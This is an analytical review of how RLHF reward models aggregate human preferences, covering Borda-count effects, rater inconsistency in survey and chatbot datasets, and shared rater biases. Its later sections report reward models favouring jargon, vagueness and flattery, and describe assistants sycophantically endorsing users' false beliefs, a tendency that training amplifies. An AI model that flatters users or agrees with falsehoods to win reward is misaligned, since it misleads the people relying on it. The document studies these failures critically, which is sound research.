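If a rater's error includes a systematic part, the rater judges each answer by μ(a) + b(a) + ε(a), where μ(a) is the answer's latent utility, b(a) is a fixed bias for or against it, and ε(a) is the remaining error. When the remaining errors are independent and identically distributed, the proof for harmless errors still applies, but to the sum μ(a) + b(a), so the reward model ranks answers by latent utility plus bias. If these errors also follow a Gumbel distribution, the model correctly estimates the differences in this sum between answers.

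A bias that is the same for every answer cancels out. When the bias differs between two answers, their order flips if that difference outweighs the gap in latent utility. In the earlier example of a careful answer and an overvalued confident one, a single comparison favours the careful answer 38% of the time. With 101 comparisons, the chance that most favour it is below 1%.

Evidence that a reward model has converged is therefore little assurance against errors of this kind. In the hidden-context model, the average of u(a,z) over z includes the bias b(a), so a method could find average utility perfectly and still reproduce the bias.

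### Ranks in place of amounts

Even when z contains no mistakes, the Borda order can differ from the order of average utility. Siththaranjan and colleagues give an example with three answers. Answer a is worth 10 in 60% of contexts and 0 in the rest. Answer b is worth 3 in 90% of contexts and 1 in the rest, where a is also worth 0. Answer c is always worth 2. The average utilities are 6, 2.8 and 2.

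Raters choose a over b with probability 0.6, a over c with probability 0.6, and b over c with probability 0.9. In each pair, the majority prefers the answer with the higher average utility. The reward model still ranks b first, in line with the Borda counts, which are 0.57 for a, 0.60 for b and 0.33 for c. Solving the first-order conditions without the penalty puts b's score 0.15 above a's, although a's average utility is 3.2 higher.

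This happens because the Borda count averages an answer's rank over contexts, while average utility averages its value. In each context, an answer beats some share of the other answers (with ties counting as half), and its Borda count is the average of that share over all contexts. When a is worth 10, it ranks first, and it would still rank first if it were worth 3.01.

The Borda count tends to favour answers that nobody minds. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives a summarisation example in which one third of users strongly favour long summaries, one third strongly favour short ones, and one third slightly prefer a medium length. Long and short summaries each have an average utility of 1.33, against 1 for medium ones, but the Borda count ranks medium summaries first.

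### What comparisons cannot reveal

Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that no training method can always find the order of average utility from comparisons alone. Their proof uses two answers, a and b. Answer a is always worth 0. In one population, b is worth 3 in half of all contexts and −1 in the other half, for an average of 1. In another, b is worth 1 in half of contexts and −3 in the other half, for an average of −1.

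Average utility is higher for b in the first population and for a in the second. Yet raters in both populations choose b exactly half the time, so the two datasets are statistically identical. Any fixed procedure will produce the same ranking for both populations, and that ranking must be wrong for at least one. Collecting more comparisons cannot help, because the populations differ only in how strongly raters feel.

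This proof assumes that raters make no random errors once the context is fixed. Shirali and colleagues extended the impossibility to continuous models of choice, including Bradley–Terry, so it holds even when raters' inconsistency carries information about how strong their preferences are. Halpern and colleagues attribute the problem to the curvature of the function that turns utility gaps into choice probabilities. If the probability of choosing an option rose linearly with its utility advantage, the average probability would reveal the average gap. But the relationship can't be linear for gaps of every size, because probabilities must stay between 0 and 1. The logistic curve flattens as the gap grows, so raters with very strong preferences get too little weight.

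How much average utility can this cost? Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, assume that each rater follows her own Bradley–Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1. They compare the best achievable average utility with the average utility that a method achieves in the worst case. If each rater supplies one comparison and there are many possible answers, no method can guarantee a ratio below

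(β/2) × (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

This comes to 1.08 at β = 1, 2.5 at β = 5 and 5.0 at β = 10. For the Borda count, the proven upper limit is the square of this number, about 25 at β = 10.

The possible loss grows as raters become more reliable. When β is low, raters with a weak preference often click on the answer they like less, and raters with a strong preference seldom do, so the clicks contain some information about strength. When β is high, both almost always click on the answer they prefer, so the clicks contain little of that information. These figures come from populations constructed to make the loss as large as possible, and typical losses may be much smaller.

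Asking the same rater again can recover the missing information. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, suppose that a rater compares the same pair d times in the same context, with fresh random slips each time. If answer a wins W of the d comparisons, one of their methods estimates the utility gap as

[(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))] / β

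and averages these estimates over contexts. For a true gap of 1 at β = 1, the estimate averages 0.46 with one comparison, 0.69 with two, 0.93 with five and 0.99 with ten. The shortfall shrinks exponentially, so to distinguish answers whose average utilities are ten times closer together, one needs only a fixed number of extra repeats per context. A more obvious method, which estimates each gap by maximum likelihood within its known limits and then averages, can need a hundred times as many repeats.

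Current datasets contain few such repeats. In January 2024, the data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two language models, held 240,000 votes from 90,000 users, an average of fewer than three each. The method also requires a known β and slips that are independent across repeats, but a rater who remembers her earlier choice may repeat it. If she is biased towards confident answers, that bias will appear in all ten repeats, and the method will count it as part of her utility.

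### Whether the average is worth finding

Average utility is a reasonable goal when z stands for people with different interests. In the college-admissions example, the average includes how much a low-income student gains from hearing about the Pell Grant, while the Borda count reflects only that such students are a minority. Shirali and colleagues also support average utility with a more formal result. Comparisons cannot determine the zero point of anyone's reward, and a combined ranking can be independent of that arbitrary choice only if it comes from a weighted sum of individual rewards. Equal weights are the natural choice, though Shirali and colleagues accept that a policymaker might have reasons to give disadvantaged people more weight.

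None of this applies when the hidden context z is a mistake. Stanford's chapter cites studies in which doctors' prescribing changed over the day as they grew tired. A system that learned equally from all their prescriptions would treat the effects of fatigue as medical preferences. If a doctor's alert judgement is available, it is a better target than the average of their alert and exhausted judgements. The goal is to learn the latent utility μ(a), which equals the average over z only if the mistakes cancel out.

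The three-answer example has several possible interpretations, each with a different best answer. In the example, 60% of raters act as though a is worth 10, and 40% act as though it is worth 0.

- They may be different people with different needs. Then the average of 6 means something, and a should come first.
- Answer a may contain a serious error that makes it worthless, which 60% of raters miss. Then the average of 6 is an illusion, and b should come first, as it does under the Borda count.
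- Answer a may be worth 10 to everyone, but 40% of raters misunderstand it. Then a should come first by an even wider margin than the averages suggest.

The choices are the same in all three cases, so the reward model is too. The Borda count's insensitivity to extreme values is harmful in the first and third cases and helpful in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues make a related point about values, that catering to whoever has the most extreme preferences could be quite dangerous. Choosing between the readings requires an assumption about how raters err. A similar difficulty arises for a single person's planner, the rule that turns her rewards into choices.

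### The other answers in the sample

If the Bradley–Terry formula were true of raters, it would not matter how often developers sampled each pair, because the correct scores would fit every pair at once. When the formula is false, the fit has to sacrifice accuracy on some pairs, and it sacrifices the rare ones. If developers draw both answers independently, with probability D(b) of drawing b, the theorem holds for a weighted Borda count,

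BC(a) = Σ D(b) × p(a,b)

so an answer's rank depends partly on which opponents it faces.

In the three-answer example, b beats c easily and a does not. With uniform sampling, c makes up a third of the draws and b ranks first, but a would rank first if c made up less than a quarter. If the pool also contains two close paraphrases of b that raters treat exactly like b, c's share falls to a fifth and a overtakes b. Generating more versions of b therefore lowers its rank, although nobody's opinion of any answer has changed. Halpern and colleagues warn that language models produce such near-copies all the time.

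The hard-to-judge answer is even more vulnerable, ranking first only if the poor answer makes up less than about 3.5% of the draws. Removing obviously bad answers before raters see them could therefore help a good but hard-to-judge answer, while adding easy comparisons could hurt it.

Shirali and colleagues constructed a case with two equally common types of user in which raising the share of a third answer from 2% to 4% switches first place from one of the other two answers, with an average utility of 5, to the other, with an average of 4.5. So small a change is enough because those two answers' Borda counts are almost tied.

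For more realistic cases, they used 1,519 questions from 19 Pew Research Center surveys. They estimated how much each group of respondents valued each option, then tested whether sampling the options differently would change the Borda order. It did for 306 questions (20%), and the top option changed in 136 of these. For half of the 306, moving less than 23% of the sampling probability between options was enough. One question asked how likely people were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. The Borda count with uniform sampling ranked the third of four options first, whereas the average reward was highest for the fourth, "not at all likely".

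For the other 80% of questions, the order did not change. These figures concern survey answers, and nobody has published the same count for pairs of chatbot replies. They also allow any change in sampling, including changes no developer would make. Still, developers do not sample uniformly. Stanford's chapter notes that labelling pipelines may include more long or controversial outputs, and Gölz and colleagues point out that Chatbot Arena deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

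The KL penalty, which keeps the policy near its starting model, can make the outcome worse. Gölz and colleagues describe a case in which nearly all comparisons involve an answer c that raters like but the starting model almost never produces. The reward model learns mainly how two other answers, a and b, compare with c. The penalty then keeps the policy from moving to c, leaving a and b, whose relative value the scores represent worst. In such cases the possible loss of average utility grows exponentially with β. If developers choose the two answers in a pair together instead of drawing them independently, the loss has no upper limit.

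### Why it often works anyway

RLHF has produced popular products despite these problems. *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi et al., 2025) offers an explanation based on cost. Paying two raters to label the same pair costs twice as much, so developers usually pay one. The recorded probability for each pair is then 0 or 1, and an answer's Borda count is its number of wins divided by the number of answers. An answer that beats all the others has the most wins and gets the highest score. If the labels form a consistent ranking, the reward model reproduces it.

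The guarantee concerns the labels, and a single label can be wrong. In the earlier example with the hard-to-judge answer, if one rater labels each of the three pairs, answer a wins both of its comparisons only 32% of the time, while answer b wins both of its own 49% of the time. In the remaining 19%, the labels form a cycle, which gives all three answers the same score. A reward model can therefore reproduce the recorded winner and still prefer the wrong answer. Real reward models share parameters across prompts, so they probably average over many similar comparisons. That would restore probabilities between 0 and 1, and therefore the ordinary Borda count.

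Xiao and colleagues call the good behaviour largely incidental, a result of tight budgets. For datasets with several raters per pair, they propose replacing the individual labels with the majority's choice before training. The reward model then ranks answers by how many others they beat by majority vote, which voting theorists call the Copeland rule. Halpern and colleagues note that many developers already reduce their labels to majority votes because they regard the minority's labels as noise.

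Majority votes would give the right order in both three-answer examples, since most raters prefer a to each of its rivals. But in the hard-to-judge case, only 51.3% prefer a to b, so developers would need nearly 4,000 raters to compare that pair for a 95% chance that the vote favoured a. Majority voting also doesn't correct a bias that most raters share. If 62% of them prefer the confident answer to the better one, a vote among many raters raises the chance of error from 62% to nearly 100%.

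## How consistent individual raters are with themselves

The idea of latent utility assumes that a rater's choices vary around stable underlying preferences. Asking her the same question twice would test this, but preference datasets rarely contain such repeats, so the best-known evidence comes from political surveys and gambling experiments.

### Answers without opinions

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported on a panel of American voters who had answered the same policy questions several times over four years. On a typical question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews, compared with the 10 in 20 expected if everyone had answered by flipping a coin.

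Perhaps people had changed their minds. But if they had done so gradually, someone's second answer should have predicted her third better than her first did, because it was more recent. Converse found that the two predicted it about equally well. He concluded that the panel mixed people with a fixed opinion and people who answered at random. If s is the share with a fixed opinion, the share who give the same answer twice is

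s + (1 − s)/2

which equals 13/20 when s = 0.3. On this reading, 70% of people had no opinion on the typical question and answered anyway. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude.

The two-group model fitted the answers to one question almost perfectly. That question was about the roles of government and private business in areas like housing and electrical power. The model fitted the other questions less well, and Converse thought a few people had really changed their minds on those. Vague questions could also make answers unstable, but he found that people who had brought up an issue unprompted gave much steadier answers about it, so the wording was clear enough for people who cared about the issue.

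Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that RLHF has the same problem, and that developers should check whether raters' answers express preferences at all before deciding how to combine them. They accept that comparing two concrete outputs is often easier than answering a question about policy, and they expect non-attitudes mainly where raters judge harm, political neutrality or other matters of value.

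### Preferences made on the spot

People with real opinions can still contradict themselves when the question changes form. In 1971 Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic had people choose between two gambles and also put a price on each. One gamble offered a good chance of a small prize (say, an 80% chance of $5) and the other a small chance of a large one (say, a 10% chance of $40). Many people chose the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one. The usual explanation is that people focus more on the prize when naming a price and more on the odds when choosing.

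No single utility scale can produce this preference reversal, because the two methods rank the same gambles in opposite orders. Anyone who converts raters' scores into choices, or choices into scores, has to assume that such reversals don't happen with chatbot answers.

Slovic argued in a 1995 article that people seldom have a complete ranking in their heads, so when asked for a preference they put one together from whatever considerations seem relevant at the time. The political scientist John Zaller gave a similar account of opinions, in which a person holds many considerations, some of which conflict, and her answer depends on which of them come to mind.

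The hidden-context model can represent a constructed preference of this kind by letting z stand for the considerations that came to mind. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that this is often reasonable. A rater who picks A in 75% of contexts has a weak preference for A, and developers can defend training on it. But they object that choice probabilities alone do not distinguish this rater from one whose choices depend on the wording or the order of presentation. The probabilities also do not distinguish a rater who is evenly torn from one who has no view, since both pick A half the time.

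### Two datasets of scores

To look for these patterns in data about AI systems, Ghafouri and colleagues chose two datasets in which the same person had scored very similar items.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield et al., 2024) contains 8,011 live conversations between 1,500 people and 21 language models. Up to four models answered a participant's opening message, and the participant scored each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software stored the slider's position as a number from 1 to 100, which participants never saw. The model the participant liked best then continued the conversation, giving two replies at each turn for the participant to score.

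In *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) asked 100 people to rate how harmful 150 requests to an AI system were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Most of the requests were borderline. Each rater saw them in a different random order. The median time for the whole task, including questionnaires, was 65 minutes.

Ghafouri and colleagues represented the meaning of each prompt as a vector and compared prompts by the cosine similarity of their vectors, which is 1 for identical prompts. They took pairs of similar prompts scored by the same rater and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points, roughly one standard deviation of the within-rater score shifts.

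| | PRISM | PluriHarms |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum similarity of the prompts | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Pairs compared | 683 | 673 |
| Inconsistent pairs | 136 (19.9%) | 240 (35.7%) |
| Median rate per rater | 56.4% | 36.7% |

They read the last row as evidence that inconsistency is routine for the typical rater, and not a fault of a few careless ones.

The PRISM column does not support that reading well, because the similarity test compared only prompts. Of the 136 inconsistent pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 of these also had the same answer. In most of the rest, the rater may have been using the slider as intended, to show that they liked one answer better than another.

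The median of 56.4% also seems to come from a much larger pool than the 683 pairs. An appendix to the paper counts 43,933 similar pairs in PRISM, of which 54.9% are inconsistent. One would expect closer prompts to receive closer scores, but this share stays between 54% and 55% whether the minimum similarity is 0.60 or 1.00, probably because the pool consists mostly of different models' answers to the same message. Four answers make six pairs, so 8,011 conversations could supply about 48,000 pairs.

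### The same answer, scored twice

The stricter test in PRISM uses cases where one rater scored the same answer from the same model to the same prompt more than once. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 such cases among the inconsistent pairs, with scores that differed by 15 to 90 points and by 35 on average. They sorted these cases into four types.

| Type | Cases | Example | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
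| Non-attitude | 25 (57%) | A polite reply to "Hello" | 10, 50, 100 |
| Constructed preference | 14 (32%) | A neutral reply to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 87, 54 |
| Measurement artifact | 4 (9%) | A reply that only repeats the user's message | 47, 1 |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | 1 (2%) | Agreement with a remark about people who lead insurrections | 63, 85 |

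The first two types are easy to understand. It is hard to think of a preference that would make someone score the same greeting at 10 and later at 100. The same person could find the neutral reply about Kanye West balanced on one occasion and evasive on another. A measurement artifact is a score that suggests the rater misunderstood the task or did not read the answer.

Ghafouri and colleagues assigned each case to a category by considering the kind of content, the quality of the reply, the gap between the scores, whether several standards of judgement conflicted, and whether anyone could plausibly hold a stable preference about it. They classified all 18 cases of generic content, such as greetings and thanks, as non-attitudes. They count this as evidence that their categories are meaningful, but some of the match was bound to appear because they had used the kind of content to choose the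 category. They acknowledge that other researchers might sort borderline cases differently, and that nobody can directly observe whether a rater had an attitude.

All 44 cases already had a gap of at least 15 points, so they cannot show how often raters contradict themselves. Kirk and colleagues had earlier found a separate set of 44 cases, not selected for inconsistency, in which a person's opening message received identical answers, usually from two models of the same family. That person's scores for the identical answers differed by a median of 1 point and an average of 5.8, and by 6.25 or less in three quarters of the cases. When different people scored the same answer to the same prompt, their scores spanned 35.4 points on average.

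This makes raters look much more consistent, but the test was easy because nearly all the identical answers appeared together and the rater could see that they matched. Some of the cases that Ghafouri and colleagues describe as repeats over time may also have appeared side by side, since PRISM offered two replies from one model at every turn after the first. A rater who gives 87 and 54 to identical replies on one screen probably hasn't changed her view of Kanye West, and carelessness with the slider would be a simpler explanation.

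### The same request in other words

PluriHarms has no repeated prompts, so Ghafouri and colleagues used it to study how wording affects ratings. Their 673 observations come from only seven pairs of prompts, with each pair rated by 90 to 100 people. One researcher judged that in three of the pairs, both prompts made the same request in different words. In the other four, one prompt was more harmful, for example because it asked for more graphic detail.

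The 35.7% of pairs counted as inconsistent therefore include some good judgement. In about 106 of these 240 pairs, the rater gave the worse prompt a clearly higher harm rating. The detailed analysis counts these pairs as consistent, which lowers the inconsistency rate to about 20%. In another 31 observations, the rater scored the milder prompt as more harmful by over 15 points.

The three equivalent pairs are a better test of the effect of wording. Across 281 observations, the two ratings differed by 15 points or less in 70.8% of cases, by 16 to 30 in 12.5%, and by more than 30 in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to one version of a request for help interfering with an industrial plant's safety systems and 0 to the other.

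| Equivalent pair | Average ratings | Raters more than 30 points apart |
|---|---|---|
| Education of a bank's executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in software | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
| Interfering with an industrial plant | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Ghafouri and colleagues attribute the large gaps to wording. For the software pair, the averages differ by only 1.1 points, so individual raters' shifts up and down nearly cancelled out. Random error could produce the same pattern. Distinguishing it from an effect of wording would require people who rated the identical prompt twice, and PluriHarms has none. For the industrial pair, the averages differ by 14.9 points, which could be a real effect of wording. However, one version described a goal that might sound legitimate, so some raters may have thought it was a less hostile request.

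A supplementary survey added little. Fifteen people rated two pairs of reworded prompts about harm, and two of them (about 13%) changed their ratings by 15 points or more.

### Are inconsistent raters more lenient?

If self-contradiction were random error, it would tend to average out. Ghafouri and colleagues report that in PluriHarms it has a direction: inconsistent raters judge prompts less harmful. For this they used a different measure of inconsistency, which needs no similar pairs. They had three language models sort the prompts into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and kept the labels on which all three agreed. For each rater and each theme with at least five prompts they computed

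inconsistency ratio = variance of her ratings within the theme / expected variance for a random group of her ratings of the same size

A ratio near 1 means a rater scores prompts on one theme no more alike than prompts picked at random. Most raters averaged below 1. The half with the lower ratios gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, and the correlation between a rater's ratio and their average rating was −0.65.

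This measure can make a discerning rater look inconsistent. Prompts on one theme may range from nearly harmless to plainly dangerous, and a rater who notices the difference will have high variance within the theme.

The cap at 100 could also produce part of the correlation. Suppose one rater gives five prompts on a serious theme 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100, and gives five other prompts 0, 20, 40, 60 and 80. That rater's ratio for the serious theme is 0.25. A stricter rater adds 30 points to every score but can't go above 100, so she gives the serious prompts 90, 100, 100, 100 and 100, and her ratio is 0.03. She looks eight times as consistent, although her standard differs only by a fixed shift. Lenient raters' scores can similarly bunch at 0 on mild themes, which would work in the opposite direction. It is hard to say which effect is larger without a simulation.

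In their most quoted result, Ghafouri and colleagues report that filtering out inconsistent raters flips the majority label for 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew five raters for each prompt and labeled it harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. But in their appendix, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters, instead of from everyone, flips 17 of 150 labels (11.3%). Drawing only from the less consistent half flips 11. The two counts add up to 18.7% of prompts, so the headline figure seems to combine the effects of two opposite filters.

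Even 11% would matter for a safety dataset, but many of the prompts are borderline by design, so small changes in who votes will flip the result for some of them. The appendix doesn't report how many results flip when a random half of the raters is used, which would show how many flips to expect from chance. Ghafouri and colleagues also say nobody yet knows whether filtering or reweighting raters in this way would improve a reward model.

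### Inattention and richer noise models

A simpler explanation is that raters sometimes stop paying attention. Ghafouri and colleagues reply that inconsistency persists among people who pass attention checks and do well on clear cases. Li and colleagues had placed three checks among the PluriHarms prompts, each telling the rater what range of scores to use, and excluded the 8 of 108 people who failed any. The remaining raters gave plainly harmful prompts an average score of 92 and plainly harmless ones 7. This rules out people who clicked at random throughout, though someone could pass three checks and still lose attention occasionally.

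The pair of questions about bank executives allows a rough estimate of how often that happens. Suppose raters sometimes pick a score at random, equally often on every prompt. For 5% of raters to score that pair more than 30 points apart, raters would have to pick at random on about 4% of prompts. At that rate, only about 3% would score the industrial pair that far apart, but 24% did. Inattention therefore explains little of the larger gaps, unless raters are much less attentive on technical prompts. Uncertainty about technical material could still explain a good deal.

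Screening out unreliable raters in advance would not be easy. Age, education, politics and psychological traits predicted almost none of the variation in the inconsistency ratio, and raters did not divide into a reliable group and an unreliable one.

Another objection is that statisticians already have tools for this, such as a separate noise level for each rater or item. Ghafouri and colleagues agree that these models exist but argue that the four types need different treatment. They say developers should discard non-attitudes, ask again more carefully where preferences are constructed, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences. They add that ordinary noise models are poorly suited to inconsistency that leans towards leniency.

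The second part of this reply is weaker than the first because it depends on a correlation that the end of the scale may have inflated. Still, a measure of consistency is not enough to sort answers into types. A rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass every repeat test, even if the developers meant "emotionally supportive", and so will a rater who always prefers a confident tone.

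### Repeated choices between AI outputs

PRISM and PluriHarms contain scores, while most reward models learn from choices, and a rater can be consistent in one but not the other. If a generous mood raises all her scores equally, her choices stay the same. But if she scores two answers at 70 and 71, a 2-point shift in either score can reverse her choice.

Few studies have asked people to repeat a choice between two AI outputs. In one of them, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which concerns how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten raters repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer both times in 68.0% of cases, with a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The figure was 73.9% when the rater had at first called one answer "much better" and 58.6% when the rater had called it "slightly better". These percentages work out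 to 34 of 46 and 17 of 29, so the difference could easily be chance. The researchers nevertheless thought the "slightly better" choices too unreliable to use for testing models.

The 68% is close to Converse's 13 in 20 and can be explained in the same way. Leaving ties aside, 36% of the choices could come from fixed preferences and 64% from coin flips. Or every choice could come from a weak preference, with each rater picking her favourite 80% of the time, since 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. The second explanation is the Bradley–Terry model with a reward gap of 1.39. A third session would not separate the two, because both predict the same answer all three times in 52% of cases. With four sessions, the first predicts the same answer every time in 44% of cases and the second in 41%, and telling them apart would take a couple of thousand comparisons.

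Repeating questions to the same rater is also the only way to find out how much of the disagreement between raters comes from each rater's own inconsistency. If all raters had the same probability of choosing each answer, two different raters would agree as often as one rater agrees with herself. Lasting differences between raters make them agree less often than that. *Same Words, Different Judgments* (2026) notes that earlier work has generally reported only agreement between raters, at 73% to 77% for summaries and 63% for judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness. Self-agreement of 68% falls between these figures. The tasks differ too much to subtract one figure from another, but raters' own inconsistency could plausibly account for a large part of the apparent disagreement between them.

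Raters may also change their answers because their judgment has improved. In *Measuring Preferred Representation in AI-generated Images with Community Scorers* (2026), one person rescored a set of AI-generated images after six months. Her scores mostly moved by a single step, and the researchers concluded from examples that she had become more sensitive to errors in how the images represented her community. This is one person's data, but any rater who learns on the job could change in the same way. Such drift distorts comparisons between scores from different months more than choices between two images on one screen, because the rater judges both images by the same standard.

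*LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, found almost no preference for answers on one side of the screen. Leaving out ties, two groups of about 30 raters chose the left-hand answer 50.8% and 50.9% of the time. There was also no sign that strong left and right preferences in different raters were cancelling out in these averages. The raters' individual rates had standard deviations of 5.3 and 6.4 percentage points, while coin flips over the roughly 49 comparisons each person made would give about 7. These results don't show that each rater would make the same choice if the two answers swapped places, because testing that would require showing her both orders.

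There is even less evidence on fatigue. Experiments that measure how people's judgements of AI outputs change as they tire seem to be very rare, and the idea that distressing work shifts raters' preferences remains a hypothesis. A study designed like PluriHarms could test for fatigue with little extra effort. Each person sees the prompts in a different random order, so every prompt comes early for some raters and late for others. Any systematic difference between a prompt's early and late ratings would have to come from the raters' time on the task.

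## Biases that raters share, and how training amplifies them

A rater with a steady bias passes every repeat test because she makes the same mistake each time. If her colleagues share the bias, the data can look more reliable, because they will agree with one another. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk point out that quality checks based on agreement don't remove a shared bias.

Researchers have found some of these biases in people's own judgements or in the labels, and others mainly in reward models, which can learn preferences that few raters have. Training can then turn a slight preference into something the policy does in nearly every response.

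### Confident answers hide their mistakes

In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied the tone of language models' answers by telling the models to answer either "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively" or cautiously, as if unfamiliar with the topic. Raters could not see this instruction. The models summarised news articles, described products and explained how to do things. One group of raters marked errors in the answers, and another scored overall quality from 1 to 5. The researchers also checked 300 answers themselves. The table gives the share of answers with factual errors.

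| Tone | Reported by raters | Found by Hosking and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hesitant | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Raters reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, although the researchers found more errors there than in either of the other two types. Raters reported more than one error for every two the researchers found in hesitant answers, but only about one for every eleven in assertive answers. They missed these errors even though their instructions told them to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

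Each figure in the last column is based on roughly 50 to 60 answers, so the lower accuracy of the assertive answers may be due to chance. Hesitant answers also tended to be shorter, with fewer claims that could be wrong. But the gap between 2.2% and 24.6% is too large to be chance.

Hosking and colleagues found this bias in people's judgements, though they collected error marks and scores rather than choices between answers. The correlation between assertiveness and overall quality was 0.68, which could mean that raters reward an assertive tone or that good answers tend to sound assertive. In an earlier experiment, factual errors lowered the overall score much less than refusals to answer.

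It is less clear whether RLHF passes the bias on to models. At the same quality score, Llama 2 13B, which Meta trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than Command 52B, which Cohere trained on preference scores using a different method. Hosking and colleagues call this result preliminary because the two models also differ in many other ways.

### Length, jargon, flattery and vagueness

The evidence for several other biases comes mostly from reward models. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) used pairs of answers that differed mainly in one feature: length, jargon, flattery, vagueness or the use of lists. To add jargon, for example, a language model rewrote "Exercise helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" as a sentence about "hemodynamic homeostasis". It then rewrote that sentence in plain language, so both answers in the pair were rewrites.

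Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature. Bharadwaj and colleagues compared the majority's choice with the choices of four reward models and three general language models acting as judges. The models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of evaluations, and the reward models' choices differed in more than half of the pairs for jargon and vagueness. On average, people were slightly less likely to prefer an answer with more of the feature (correlation −0.12), while a reward model was more likely to prefer it (+0.36).

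To find where the reward models got these preferences, Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from Skywork, the dataset used to train all four. When only one of the two answers contained a list, that answer was marked as the better one 65.5% of the time. The figure for jargon was 54.4%. Bharadwaj and colleagues describe the labels as human choices, but *Verbalized Sampling*, a 2025 paper on the loss of variety in AI writing, describes them as a hybrid, so people may not be the only source of the skew.

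Even an accurate reward model can seem to exaggerate such a skew. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a choice rate of 54.4% corresponds to a reward gap of 0.18. A reward model that learned exactly this gap would score the answer with jargon higher than an otherwise identical plain one in 100% of such pairs. Bharadwaj and colleagues count how often the score is higher, not by how much. They also count a human tie as a vote against the version with more of the feature, which may create some apparent conflicts.

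Neither point explains why people in the test tended to disfavour features that the reward models scored highly. One likely reason is that jargon in ordinary answers often comes with real expertise. The reward model is trained only on which answers raters chose, so it may learn to score answers higher for the jargon itself. When Bharadwaj and colleagues isolated the jargon, people could see that it added nothing.

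Reward models shared some biases with people. They preferred lists in 89.5% of pairs, and the human majority nearly always agreed. They picked flattering answers about as often as people did, though they conflicted with the majority on about 40% of individual pairs. Language models acting as judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. Labeling data with such judges can therefore add a preference for flattery that human raters don't have.

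The reward models chose the longer answer in 60.1% of pairs. Hosking and colleagues' raters also gave higher scores to longer answers, up to the point where the answers became repetitive. But training a model to be an assistant can also bias it towards length. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, followed two families of open models through training and had each version judge pairs of short stories. Training made the models more sensitive to length and to the order in which the stories appeared.

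### From a slight preference to a habit

Write π₀(a) for the starting model's probability of giving answer a, and π(a) for the policy's. For each prompt, the last stage of training maximises the average score minus the KL penalty, or

Σ π(a) r(a) − τ Σ π(a) log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

where the sums run over all possible answers. At the maximum, shifting a little probability from one answer to another cannot improve the total, so the quantity

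r(a) − τ log[π(a) / π₀(a)]

must be the same for every answer. Solving for π(a) gives

π(a) = π₀(a) × exp(r(a)/τ) / Z

where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Real training algorithms only approximate this solution.

Now compare two answers, a and b. If the reward model has learned raters' choice probabilities correctly, with β = 1, then exp(r(a) − r(b)) is the odds that a rater picks a over b. Dividing the formula for a by the formula for b therefore gives

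policy's odds = starting odds × (raters' odds)^(1/τ)

Suppose raters choose an assertive answer over an equally good cautious one 60% of the time (odds of 1.5), and the starting model gives the two equally often. At τ = 1, the policy gives the assertive answer 60% of the time, as often as raters choose it. At τ = 0.25, the odds become 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the share rises to 84%. At τ = 0.1, the share is 98%.

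This amplification is also how RLHF improves a model. If raters pick the accurate answer 60% of the time, then by the same calculation the trained policy gives it 98% of the time. Training amplifies anything that raises the reward, whether or not raters would endorse it on reflection.

### Agreement with the user

Assistants often endorse a false belief that the user has expressed, a behaviour known as sycophancy, partly because of the labels they are trained on. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used features of the answers in the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF to predict which answer raters had chosen. Their predictions were right for 71.3% of held-out comparisons, about as accurate as a preference model with 52 billion parameters. Matching the user's beliefs and biases was consistently one of the most predictive features.

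That result holds other qualities constant, including truthfulness, so raters may still choose an accurate correction over a sycophantic answer in most cases. To work out when training makes sycophancy worse, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, divided the possible answers to a prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. Let q be the share of the starting model's answers that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/τ) over the agreeing answers, and m₀ the average over the correcting ones. Training changes the share that agree by

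q(1 − q)(m₁ − m₀) / [q m₁ + (1 − q) m₀]

so sycophancy rises exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀.

Shapira and colleagues observe that the change nearly vanishes when q is close to 0, because q(1 − q) is then tiny. This protects a model that seldom agrees with false beliefs, but only if training is gentle. If raters chose any agreeing answer over any correcting one 60% of the time, training with τ = 0.1 would raise the share of agreeing answers from 1% to 37%.

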